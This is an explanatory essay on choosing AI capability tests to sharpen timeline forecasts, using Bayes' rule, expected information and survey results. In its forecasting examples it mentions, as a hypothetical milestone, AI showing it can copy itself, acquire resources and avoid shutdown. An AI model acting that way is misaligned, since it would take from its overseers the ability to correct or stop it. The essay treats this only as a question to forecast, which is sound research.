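# Choosing capability tests that inform forecasts of AI timelines

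## What a capability test can tell a timeline forecaster

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some decisive level of ability, such as the ability to do most office work. People make these forecasts to find out how long they have to prepare. Nobody knows the date, so a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, which shows the chance that the event will have happened by each year. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This distribution is wide, since the middle half of the probability covers eighteen years and the last quarter covers everything after 2045, including the possibility that AGI never arrives.

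A forecaster with a distribution like this looks for earlier events that could narrow it, but there may not be any. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need twenty rolls. However many times she misses, she still expects to need twenty more, even just before the roll that shows a 1. New technology has sometimes looked this unpredictable even to its inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. A forecaster who watches capability tests assumes that AI is less like the die, and that it progresses through stages an outsider can see and put in order.

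Forecasters already use short-term questions to inform longer-term timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviews a survey about a single year of AI progress. The survey helps to track the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Near-term questions also help to assess the forecasters themselves. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers and pointed out that milestones due within a decade show how reliable individual experts are. A test result can therefore change the forecast date or how much we trust the experts who gave it.

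### The vocabulary

Suppose a man is learning French and wants to know when he could work competently in a French office. The *target event* is the development whose date he is forecasting, in this case doing that job competently. For AI, it might be a system that can replace a company's programmers. An *indicator* is an observable result, expected before the target event, that should change his estimate of its date, such as getting through a phone call in French. The *lead time* is the interval between the indicator and the target event, perhaps fourteen months in his case.

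The *expected boundary* is the edge of what people predict the best AI systems will be able to do on the date when somebody checks the test. A *near-boundary test* is one that the best AI has a real chance of passing and a real chance of failing by that date. For example, suppose a teacher thinks that by June a language student will be able to get by in a restaurant but not follow a film without subtitles. A near-boundary test for the student in June might be disputing a wrong bill.

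A test can also be too easy or too hard to be useful. If a language teacher asks her student to count to ten every month, he soon gets full marks every time. This is *saturation*, where top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good from better. If she tests him on a tenancy contract in his first and third months, he scores zero both times, although he has learned a good deal in between. This is a *floor effect*, where everyone scores near zero and real progress does not show. The *pass mark* is the score, reliability and conditions required to pass. If the test is a phone call, the teacher has to decide whether one success is enough or he needs nine in ten, and whether he may use a dictionary.

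The *value of information* of a question is how much a forecaster expects to revise a belief after learning the answer, averaged over the possible answers. It is close to zero for "will the shop open tomorrow?" if the shop opens every day. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### Two lines that people confuse

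Talk of AI being "at the boundary" confuses the limit of what AI can do, today or on the check date, with the level at which the target event happens. It helps to call the second the target level and to use *boundary* only for the expected limit on the check date.

The limit of current ability may be far from what the target event requires. In June the learner can just about handle a restaurant bill, while working in the Lyon office requires handling meetings, jokes and angry emails. A forecaster who confuses the two thresholds may conclude that the target event is near because AI has passed a test at the edge of its ability. Or the forecaster may dismiss the test because passing it would not amount to the target event, even though an indicator is only supposed to come earlier.

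AI's abilities are also uneven. *My AI Opinions* points out that AI can answer quantum physics problems, which take more intelligence than most knowledge work, yet it gets confused, hallucinates, and lacks situational awareness and the capacity to act on its own initiative. AI is therefore above the target level on one skill and below it on several others. A forecaster has to ask which of the missing skills a test measures.

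### Choosing the target event

An indicator can be interpreted only once the target event has been named. Suppose an AI writes a song that listeners cannot tell from a real one by a famous artist. That would be about the most direct evidence possible for a forecast of when record companies could do without songwriters, but it should hardly change a forecast of when software firms could do without programmers.

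Forecasts can differ greatly even when their targets differ only in degree. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, so the last nine percentage points were expected to take as long as reaching 90%. A system that takes over routine paperwork is evidence about the 90% date but may be only weak evidence about the 99% date.

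The familiar candidates for a target event all have faults. "AGI" has no agreed test, and which capabilities a system has and how strong they are matter more than generality itself. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian site Playtech, reports a Cybernews poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. They disagreed even though the pollsters had defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small and proves little about the field, but an event that a fifth of respondents place in the past and others place years ahead is a poor target for an indicator.

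"Transformative AI" originally meant AI that precipitates a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is hard to know what such a change would look like to people living through it, and "precipitates" is ambiguous. If this year's AI, with no further progress, would remake the economy over ten years, and next year's would do it in one, the definition does not settle which of them is transformative. Next year's system sets off the transition, but this year's was already capable of doing so. Whether a system is transformative also depends on the world outside it, so the same AI might be transformative in one economy and not in another.

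"High-level machine intelligence", the term used in Grace and colleagues' surveys, is much more precise. It means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But this sets a late threshold. AI that can do nearly all research, or run a company's software, could exist for years before machines meet the definition on one last difficult task, and most of the events people wanted warning of would happen in those years. An indicator that gives ample warning of high-level machine intelligence might therefore come too late to warn of those events.

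A forecaster could target those events directly by forecasting a "point of no return", the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it by much. That day would be important, but they may lose the ability gradually rather than on a single day, and anyone who tries to forecast it ends up forecasting narrower events first.

A narrow target looks better on most of these counts. Such a target is a specific capability, defined by what the AI can do, that somebody has a reason to care about. One example is AI that can replace a company's programmers, though forecasters would still have to work out how good such a system must be. For some decisions, the order in which several levels of capability arrive and the time between them matter more than the date of any single target.

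The forecaster must also say whether the target is AI that *could* do the work or AI that *does* it. *My AI Opinions* defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts under three years and a 50% chance that it lasts under ten. A capability test helps forecast when AI could do the work, but regulation and the slowness of companies delay its actual use.

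### How much the wording matters

Forecasts turn out to be sensitive to differences in wording that ought not to matter at all. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents about high-level machine intelligence. They asked a smaller group when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent supplied three points on a probability curve; the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the points and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 45 years. For every occupation it took 122 years. (People also quote the pair as 44 and 121.)

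This is strange, because a job is made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or come close. One harsh reading is that the respondents didn't base their numbers on any model of AI progress and gave whatever sounded reasonable for each question.

A fair objection to that reading is that earlier questions may have influenced the second group's answers. Its members had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last. Someone who has just put AI researchers a century away will put "all occupations" later still, to be consistent. This explanation fits fairly well for respondents with North American degrees, whose median was about 124 years for AI researchers and about 169 for all occupations. It fits less well for those with Asian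 degrees, whose median was 109 years for AI researchers but 104 for all occupations, which is inconsistent because AI research is itself an occupation.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, mentions two possible causes of the gap: the same sequence of questions, and the fact that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. They say they do not know what explains the gap, which has persisted. The first three rows below come from their paper. The last comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio that describes the round researchers answered in December 2024, which came out only in September 2026.

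| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both dates have moved closer to the present since 2022, and the gap between them has shrunk, but it is still far larger than the changes that news about AI produces. Rewording the question moved the date for every task by 56 years, compared with a move of five years between the last two rounds. The 2024 answers are also old by now, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its names.

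Forecasts vary with how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach a given percentage, and the other half gave the percentage for a given year. For machines doing every task, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, recommends pooling the task and occupation answers and showing how widely individuals differ. On the pooled answers, the median expert in 2023 gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is probably the honest summary, but it is so wide that almost no single test result would visibly change it.

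Reports can also misstate what forecasters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to the institute's report. The institute had presented one result as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually estimated that 23% of panelists would say the world looked most like the rapid scenario, which is different from estimating a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forecaster who wants to learn from a test should therefore write down the target event before seeing the result and keep the wording fixed afterwards.

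### Three kinds of test

After writing down the target event, the forecaster still has to pick the tests. Most proposed tests are of three types, and the surveys contain an example of each.

A near-boundary test is a task near the limit of what AI will probably be able to do on the check date. In October 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. For a forecaster who shared that estimate and saw a real chance of failure, building the website was a near-boundary test with a 2028 check date. Whether a task is near-boundary depends on the check date, and a task can stop being near-boundary within a year or two.

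*Human-hard tasks* are tasks chosen because few humans can do them, such as winning the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

*Embodied tasks* require a robot or some other means of physical action. The survey's example is folding laundry, which most adults can do with little attention.

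## How to calculate how informative a test will be

To choose between these kinds of test, a forecaster needs to know how far each possible result would move her forecast. She can calculate this before anyone runs the test, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She needs three numbers: how likely she thinks the target event is to come early, how likely AI is to pass the test if the event will come early, and how likely AI is to pass if it won't.

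The arithmetic is simplest with only two possibilities. Timelines are *short* if the target event happens by a chosen year, and *long* if it happens later or never. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, so anyone who shares that forecast and picks 2034 as the dividing year starts with 50% on each.

### From a result to a new forecast

Suppose a forecaster is predicting when AI will be able to replace a company's accountants, and she gives short and long timelines a 50% chance each. Her test is whether an AI can keep a small firm's books for three months without an accountant having to correct anything, and the check date is two years away. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing by then if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long.

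The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its chance if timelines are short divided by its chance if timelines are long. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, where even odds are 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is 4 to 1:

new odds of short timelines = old odds × likelihood ratio of the result

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, so it moves her odds on short timelines from 1:1 to 4:1 and raises her probability from 50% to 80%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, and lowers her probability from 50% to 20%, so either result changes her estimate by 30 percentage points.

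She could have picked any of three other tests. The first, a remote feat, is AI running the finances of a large bank for a year with no human staff. She gives this a 5% chance by the check date if timelines are short and 0.1% if they are long. The second, an easy test, is AI filling in an expense claim, which she puts at 99% if timelines are short and 95% if they are long. The third is whether some AI company will enter its system for a professional accountancy exam by the check date. That depends on the company's marketing decisions, so she puts it at 50% whether timelines are short or long.

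The remote feat will probably barely change her forecast, because she expects a pass only about one time in forty. A pass would be stronger evidence than a pass on any other test, with a likelihood ratio of 50 against 4 for the bookkeeping test, and would raise her probability from 50% to 98%. But a fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and would lower it only to 48.7%. The easy test is also unlikely to change her forecast much. A fail would cut her probability to 17%, but she will almost certainly see a pass, which would raise it by one point.

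### Why nobody can expect to be moved in a given direction

If she multiplies each new probability by the chance of reaching it and adds the results, she gets her original probability. The easy test has a 97% chance of raising her probability to 51.0% and a 3% chance of lowering it to 16.7%, which gives a weighted average of 50%. The remote feat has a 2.55% chance of raising it to 98.0% and a 97.45% chance of lowering it to 48.7%, which also gives 50%. This follows from the rules of probability, whatever numbers she uses.

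She can still expect her estimate to *probably* move in one direction. The easy test will probably raise it, but an unlikely large fall has to balance the likely small rise. If she expects AI news over the next two years to shorten her timelines on average, she already has a reason to shorten them today.

People sometimes expect their forecast to rise but don't raise it now, and they can notice this mistake themselves. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a participant who initially gave a one in a hundred million chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. On a call, the participant put the chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast at maybe 50%, and was almost certain that any change would be upward. The participant then realized that the forecast might be too low and was inclined to raise it tenfold.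 This suspicion was right, because a forecast of one in a hundred million can't fall far enough to balance a likely rise.

The same rule limits how much a confident person can expect to learn. The typical sceptic in that study gave catastrophe about a 0.1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such a person would be inconsistent if they saw more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%.

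Forecasters can also use the rule to check whether their estimates are consistent. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of an expert who starts with a forecast of roughly 10%, then estimates how likely a related event is and what the forecast would be with and without it. Weighted by the event's probability, the two conditional forecasts average 13%, so either the 10% or one of the later estimates is wrong. A forecaster who has made these estimates for a capability test can do the same calculation and may find that the result differs from her stated timeline.

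### Expected information in bits

To compare tests, the forecaster needs one number that covers both the pass and the fail. Information theory supplies it by measuring uncertainty in bits. If she gives short timelines a probability p, her uncertainty, known as *entropy*, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals one bit when p is 50%, as for a fair coin toss, and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. At 20% or 80%, it is 0.72 bits. The *expected information* of a test is her current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she will have after the result. She starts with one bit of uncertainty and will have 0.72 bits after the bookkeeping test whether AI passes or fails, so the test's expected information is 0.28 bits.

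| Test | Pass if short | Pass if long | Overall chance of a pass | Short timelines after a pass | Short timelines after a fail | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-boundary test (bookkeeping) | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Remote feat (running a bank) | 5% | 0.1% | 2.55% | 98.0% | 48.7% | 0.02 bits |
| Easy test (expense claim) | 99% | 95% | 97% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 0.01 bits |
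| Exam entry | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The near-boundary test is more than ten times as informative as the remote feat and about twenty-five times as informative as the easy test. The exam is not informative at all, although its result is exactly as uncertain as the bookkeeping test's.

The expected information also equals her uncertainty about the *test result* minus the uncertainty that would remain if she knew whether timelines were short or long. She can therefore never expect to learn more from a test than her uncertainty about its result. That limit is 0.17 bits for the remote feat and 0.19 for the easy test, however sharply they separate short timelines from long ones. It is one bit for both the bookkeeping test and the exam entry. Knowing the timeline would reduce her uncertainty about the bookkeeping result to 0.72 bits, so that test provides the other 0.28. That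 knowledge would not help her predict the exam entry, so the exam entry provides no information.

So she needs to be uncertain about the result, but that isn't enough. The short view and the long view must also predict different results. It is easy to forget this second condition when hunting for tests at the edge of AI's ability. Suppose she changes her mind about the bookkeeping test and gives AI a 60% chance of passing if timelines are short and 40% if they are long. The test is still right at the expected boundary, since its overall chance of a pass is still 50%, but its expected information drops from 0.28 bits to 0.03. That is barely better than the remote feat. (People who design exams face a similar problem and have their own measure for it, item information.)

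She has to guess all these percentages herself, and the number of bits is only as accurate as her guesses. But writing them down makes her specify how the two views differ in what they imply about a result two years away, and people often discover at this point that the views don't differ.

A forecaster with a full distribution over dates does the same calculation with more possibilities. She estimates the chance of a pass for each arrival year, or group of years, and compares the entropy of the whole distribution before and after the result. If AI passes two tests with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, and the results are independent once the timeline is known, even odds rise to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If both tests measure the same skill, the second pass adds much less evidence.

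### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute has turned this calculation into a way of scoring forecasting questions. It writes U for the event that people ultimately care about and c for a "yes" on the nearer question. In the example, U is short timelines and c is a pass. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define the value of information as

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

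Here P(U|c) means the probability of U given a "yes". KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The weights are the probabilities she assigns to each answer. The formula gives the same number as the fall in entropy, so the VOI of each of the four tests is the number of bits already in the table.

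The two are equal only on average, though, and not for each answer, as a footnote in McCaslin and colleagues' report implies. Ann, for example, starts at 80% on short timelines and uses the bookkeeping test. If AI fails it, she drops to 50%. Her forecast has moved a long way and she has learned a lot, but she is more uncertain than before.

The *percentage of maximum* is a test's VOI divided by the entropy of U. That entropy is the VOI of learning the answer with certainty. At 50/50 the entropy is one bit, so the near-boundary test scores 28%, the remote feat 2%, the easy test 1% and the exam entry zero. Ann starts with only 0.72 bits of uncertainty and expects the bookkeeping test to remove 0.18 bits, which is 25% of her maximum.

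Dividing by the maximum matters a great deal for rare events. Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose a logarithmic measure because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula above gives 0.0006 bits for the first change and 0.005 for the second, so the logarithm alone ranks them the wrong way round. As shares of the maximum, they are about 5% and 0.8%, which is the intended order.

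Comparing these scores with other work requires checking the units. The institute's published figures use logarithms to base 10, as does the code Molly gives for the same formula, despite a comment in the code that the answer is in bits. Multiplying by 3.32 converts the figures to bits. The percentage of maximum is the same in any base.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster who gives catastrophe from AI a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Asking whether AI will show this ability by 2030 is therefore worth 0.015 bits, or about 2% of her maximum, which makes it a good question by the study's standards.

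### Value of discrimination

Two people who disagree about timelines may want a test that would bring them together. The institute's measure for this is the value of discrimination, or VOD. It starts with how much Ann and Ben disagree, which it calculates by adding the divergence of her probability from his to the divergence of his from hers:

D = KL(Ann ‖ Ben) + KL(Ben ‖ Ann)

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D after a "yes" + P(not c) × D after a "no"]

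Ann and Ben will usually disagree about P(c) too, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer.

Suppose Ann gives short timelines a probability of 80% and Ben gives them 20%. They agree that the bookkeeping test has an 80% chance of being passed if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. Ann then expects a pass with 68% probability and Ben with 32%, and the compromise is 50%. After a pass, Ann's probability of short timelines is 94% and Ben's is 50%. After a fail, hers is 50% and his is 6%. Either result shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 44. Their disagreement falls from 2.4 bits to about 1.76, so the VOD is 0.64 bits, or 26% of their initial disagreement. The VOD is 2% of their initial disagreement for the remote feat, 1% for the easy test, and zero for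 the exam entry.

Most of the disagreement remains even after the good test. Ann's odds are still sixteen times Ben's, because both multiplied their odds by the same likelihood ratio. The gap in percentage points only closes as the evidence moves both probabilities towards 0% or both towards 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute says that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would resolve their disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less.

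VOD can also be negative. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50%, but Ben plans to ignore the result of the bookkeeping test because he thinks AI companies will train their systems specially for it. Ann will move to 80% or 20% depending on the result, and Ben will stay at 50%, so the test will make them disagree whatever happens. Tests of AI are quite prone to this, because people argue about what a pass means almost as much as about whether AI systems will pass.

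### What makes a question informative in practice

The Forecasting Research Institute tried out these measures in two studies. Both scored questions by how much the answers would change a forecast of whether AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100, rather than a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. The studies are still useful here because they show what happens when real people fill in the numbers.

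For *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 24 people between May 2022 and October 2023. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate short-term predictions. Each had about an hour to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then picked a smaller set, mostly questions that had scored high, for forecasts that took about twenty minutes per question. They compared 13 interview questions with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

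Among questions with an answer due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in forty). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. But all the scores were low. The best question scored 6.3% of the maximum, the second best 3.6%, and the rest below 2%.

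These are some of the superforecasters' average answers. "Relative risk" is how many times higher their estimate of extinction would be after a "yes".

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Relative risk after "yes" | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
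| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years (until 2030) | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
| AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet (by 2030) | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (by 2040) | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own (by 2030) | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

The question about human-level intelligence has the same problem as the exam entry. The superforecasters were as unsure of the answer as they could be, but neither answer would have changed their views much. It was still one of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus. People on forecasting sites mostly forecast things that matter in themselves, so a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether it would make a good indicator.

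A 6% event comes first in the table, even though the result is supposed to be uncertain, because the forecasters thought extinction was itself very unlikely, at 0.25% on average. A rare event could therefore account for much of the risk. The clearest example is the question about AI cutting people off from money and voting. One superforecaster gave this only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That scenario accounted for half of their total risk, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. A 0.5% event can't matter this much to somebody who gives short timelines a 50% chance, because it can't account for half of that 50%.

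The averages also depend heavily on that one answer. Without it, the same question's score falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and by my calculation the ninefold advantage over the popular questions shrinks to roughly sixfold.

Most of the interview questions had also passed a first round of scoring by the same eight people, while the popular questions were chosen for their popularity. Some of the gap may come from that filter rather than from the interviews.

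Scores also depend on who is asked. McCaslin and colleagues gave some of the questions to experts who were much more worried about AI and on average put the chance of extinction at 17%. The four who rated the question about human-level intelligence gave it an average of 4.2% of the maximum score, thirty times the superforecasters' figure. Four people are far too few for a reliable average, but the result shows that a question that is useless to one forecaster can be useful to another.

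The whole process was slow, with over twenty interviews and a lot of careful question-writing. Molly describes a quicker version held at a forecasting conference in 2023, about what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. Half the participants wrote nearer-term questions and the other half scored them with the VOI formula. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early language model, had written some of the questions, and the judges didn't know which. On average, they found the model's questions more informative than the human-written ones. The contest was tiny, but it suggests that coming up with candidate questions may take relatively little effort.

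### Why most capability milestones scored badly

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were worried about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

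One of the best cruxes they found in eight weeks of searching was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of one worried person and one sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

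Most milestones in ordinary AI ability scored worse. The table gives each group's median chance of a "yes" by 2030 and its median score. In the last column, the two groups are rival views, just as short and long timelines are. The column shows how much someone who thought the two groups' forecasts equally likely to be right would expect to learn about which group to believe.

| Question | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | % of maximum: worried | % of maximum: sceptics | Information about which group is right |
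|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finding | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 0.11 bits |
| AI robotics | 20% | 5% | 0.46% | 0% | 0.04 bits |
| AI writes journal articles and hit apps | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.04 bits |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% | 0.01 bits |
| AI coding | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% | 0.002 bits |

The coding question had a real chance of going either way, but it was nearly useless for telling the groups apart because they expected almost the same result. A forecaster comparing people with short and long timelines can run the same check by asking both sides how likely AI is to pass each test, then discarding the tests where their answers match. This is more demanding than asking for a task that AI will narrowly fail, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once asked a panel to name.

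The last column needs careful reading because a question can show which group forecasts the near future better while revealing little about 2100. The two groups' median forecasts that the US government would require testing of AI systems by 2030 were 80% and 10%. The same calculation gives that question 0.40 bits, more than any question in the table. But the answer would not have changed the median member's estimate of catastrophe in either group. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's success in forecasting 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

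A score also depends on how likely each person thinks a "yes" is. The sceptics gave the METR finding a 1% chance, so they expected to learn little from it. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculate the sceptics' VOI using the worried group's estimate of that chance, and the median rises more than a hundredfold. This is because the worried group thinks a "yes", which would greatly surprise the sceptics, may well happen.

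### From catastrophe to arrival dates

Tests of coding, maths and robotics could still be good indicators for timelines despite their poor scores. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100, with median chances of 88% and 90% that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains. They mainly disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans in all relevant domains, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. A coding result is only partial evidence about the first question and weak evidence about the other three. It could be strong evidence about when AI will replace a company's programmers, because coding is part of their job.

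The few-percent scores are probably too pessimistic for timeline forecasters, because the questions spanned some seventy years and many of the forecasters started very close to zero. An indicator two years away, for a target event perhaps eight years away, involves a much shorter span. But neither study measured how much better such an indicator would do, and the 28% for the bookkeeping test comes from numbers chosen to make the arithmetic clear. Real forecasters with short and long timelines may be 60/40 on a test rather than 80/20, which would remove most of its value.

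The procedure does carry over. The forecaster writes down her chance of a pass under each view, calculates her posteriors after a pass and after a fail, and checks that their average, weighted by the chance of each result, equals her prior. She does this for obscure tests as well as famous ones, since the most popular questions scored badly when someone measured them. She uses her own probabilities because a test that would change someone else's forecast may not change hers.

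## Asking for the easiest task that AI will not manage soon

A forecaster can find candidate tests by asking experts where they think the limits of AI will be. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky described asking a panel of AI researchers for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

### Why the wording works

Suppose an expert on accounting software has to name the least impressive task in her field that AI won't manage soon. If any such task would do, she could safely say "run the finances of a large bank for a year." Because she needs the least impressive one, she looks for easier tasks. She considers a small firm's books for three months, then for one month, then a box of receipts. She stops at the easiest task she still feels sure AI won't manage, so her answer shows roughly where she expects the boundary to be.

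"Very confident" pushes her answer back toward harder tasks by ruling out those that AI only might fail at. Without it, she could answer with the expense claim, since she can imagine AI failing at that too. How hard a task she names depends on what she means by the phrase, which some people use for 90% and others for 99%.

The question specifies two years because a forecaster asked about ten would struggle to rule out anything but the most impressive feats, and nobody could check her answer until it was too late to be useful. If she were asked about two weeks, she could just list what AI gets wrong today.

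The task the expert names is still not quite a near-boundary test, because if she is 95% sure that AI will fail, she gives it only a 5% chance of passing. Suppose a forecaster splits this into a 9% chance if timelines are short and 1% if they are long. Starting from even odds, a pass would raise the forecaster's probability of short timelines to 90%, but the expected information from the test is only about 0.03 bits, a tenth of that from the bookkeeping test. To get a better indicator, the forecaster should make the expert's task a little easier, or ask for a task that AI has an even chance of passing.

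### The panel's two answers

Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. When Yudkowsky asked his question, the panel fell silent, and then two people gave tentative answers. One named an embodied task, having a robot put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which a recent system had scored between 50% and 60%. This panelist was quite confident that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

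Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the researchers had no real model of AI progress behind their long timelines. He argued that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to name things that will be impossible in two.

Putting this question to a panelist on the spot is a bit unfair. He has to search through every task he can think of and decide what counts as impressive in front of an audience, and even someone with an excellent model of AI progress would need a few minutes. He also has little to gain, because he looks foolish if AI soon does the task and gets no credit if it doesn't. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was also present, and naming a task might have prompted his company to do it. A forecaster who wants good answers should probably ask in private and give people a day.

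### How the Winograd prediction turned out

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of the test, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. In the standard example, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and has to say what "it" is. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People get about 95% of these right without noticing any ambiguity, and guessing gets 50%. It seemed reasonable to suppose that a machine would need common sense about objects and people to do well.

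Yudkowsky wrote that the prediction had about a year left, so the deadline fell around the end of 2018 or soon after. The scores below for 2018 and early 2019 come from *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020), and the last score comes from *WinoGrande* (2019).

| Date | Score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 similar pronoun problems, in a competition |
| 2018 | 64% | 273 standard sentences |
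| Early 2019 | 71% | 273 standard sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 standard sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 273 standard sentences |

The panelist was right by only months, so anyone who had taken the missed deadline as a sign of slow progress would have had to change their mind before the end of 2019.

Passing the test turned out not to show common sense either. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the test's creators that engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom helped to create or run the test, concede that he was right. About 14% of the standard sentences can be solved by simple word association. For example, people repair roofs more often than they repair fallen trees, so a program can work out what was repaired just from which words tend to appear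 together.

The result also depends on how the test is scored. Each sentence has a twin with the opposite answer, and *Back to Square One* (2021) gave credit only when a system got both right. Under this rule, a version of the 2019 system fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, just below the panelist's 80%. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concludes that the best systems could resolve pronouns in short passages but had not demonstrated common sense.

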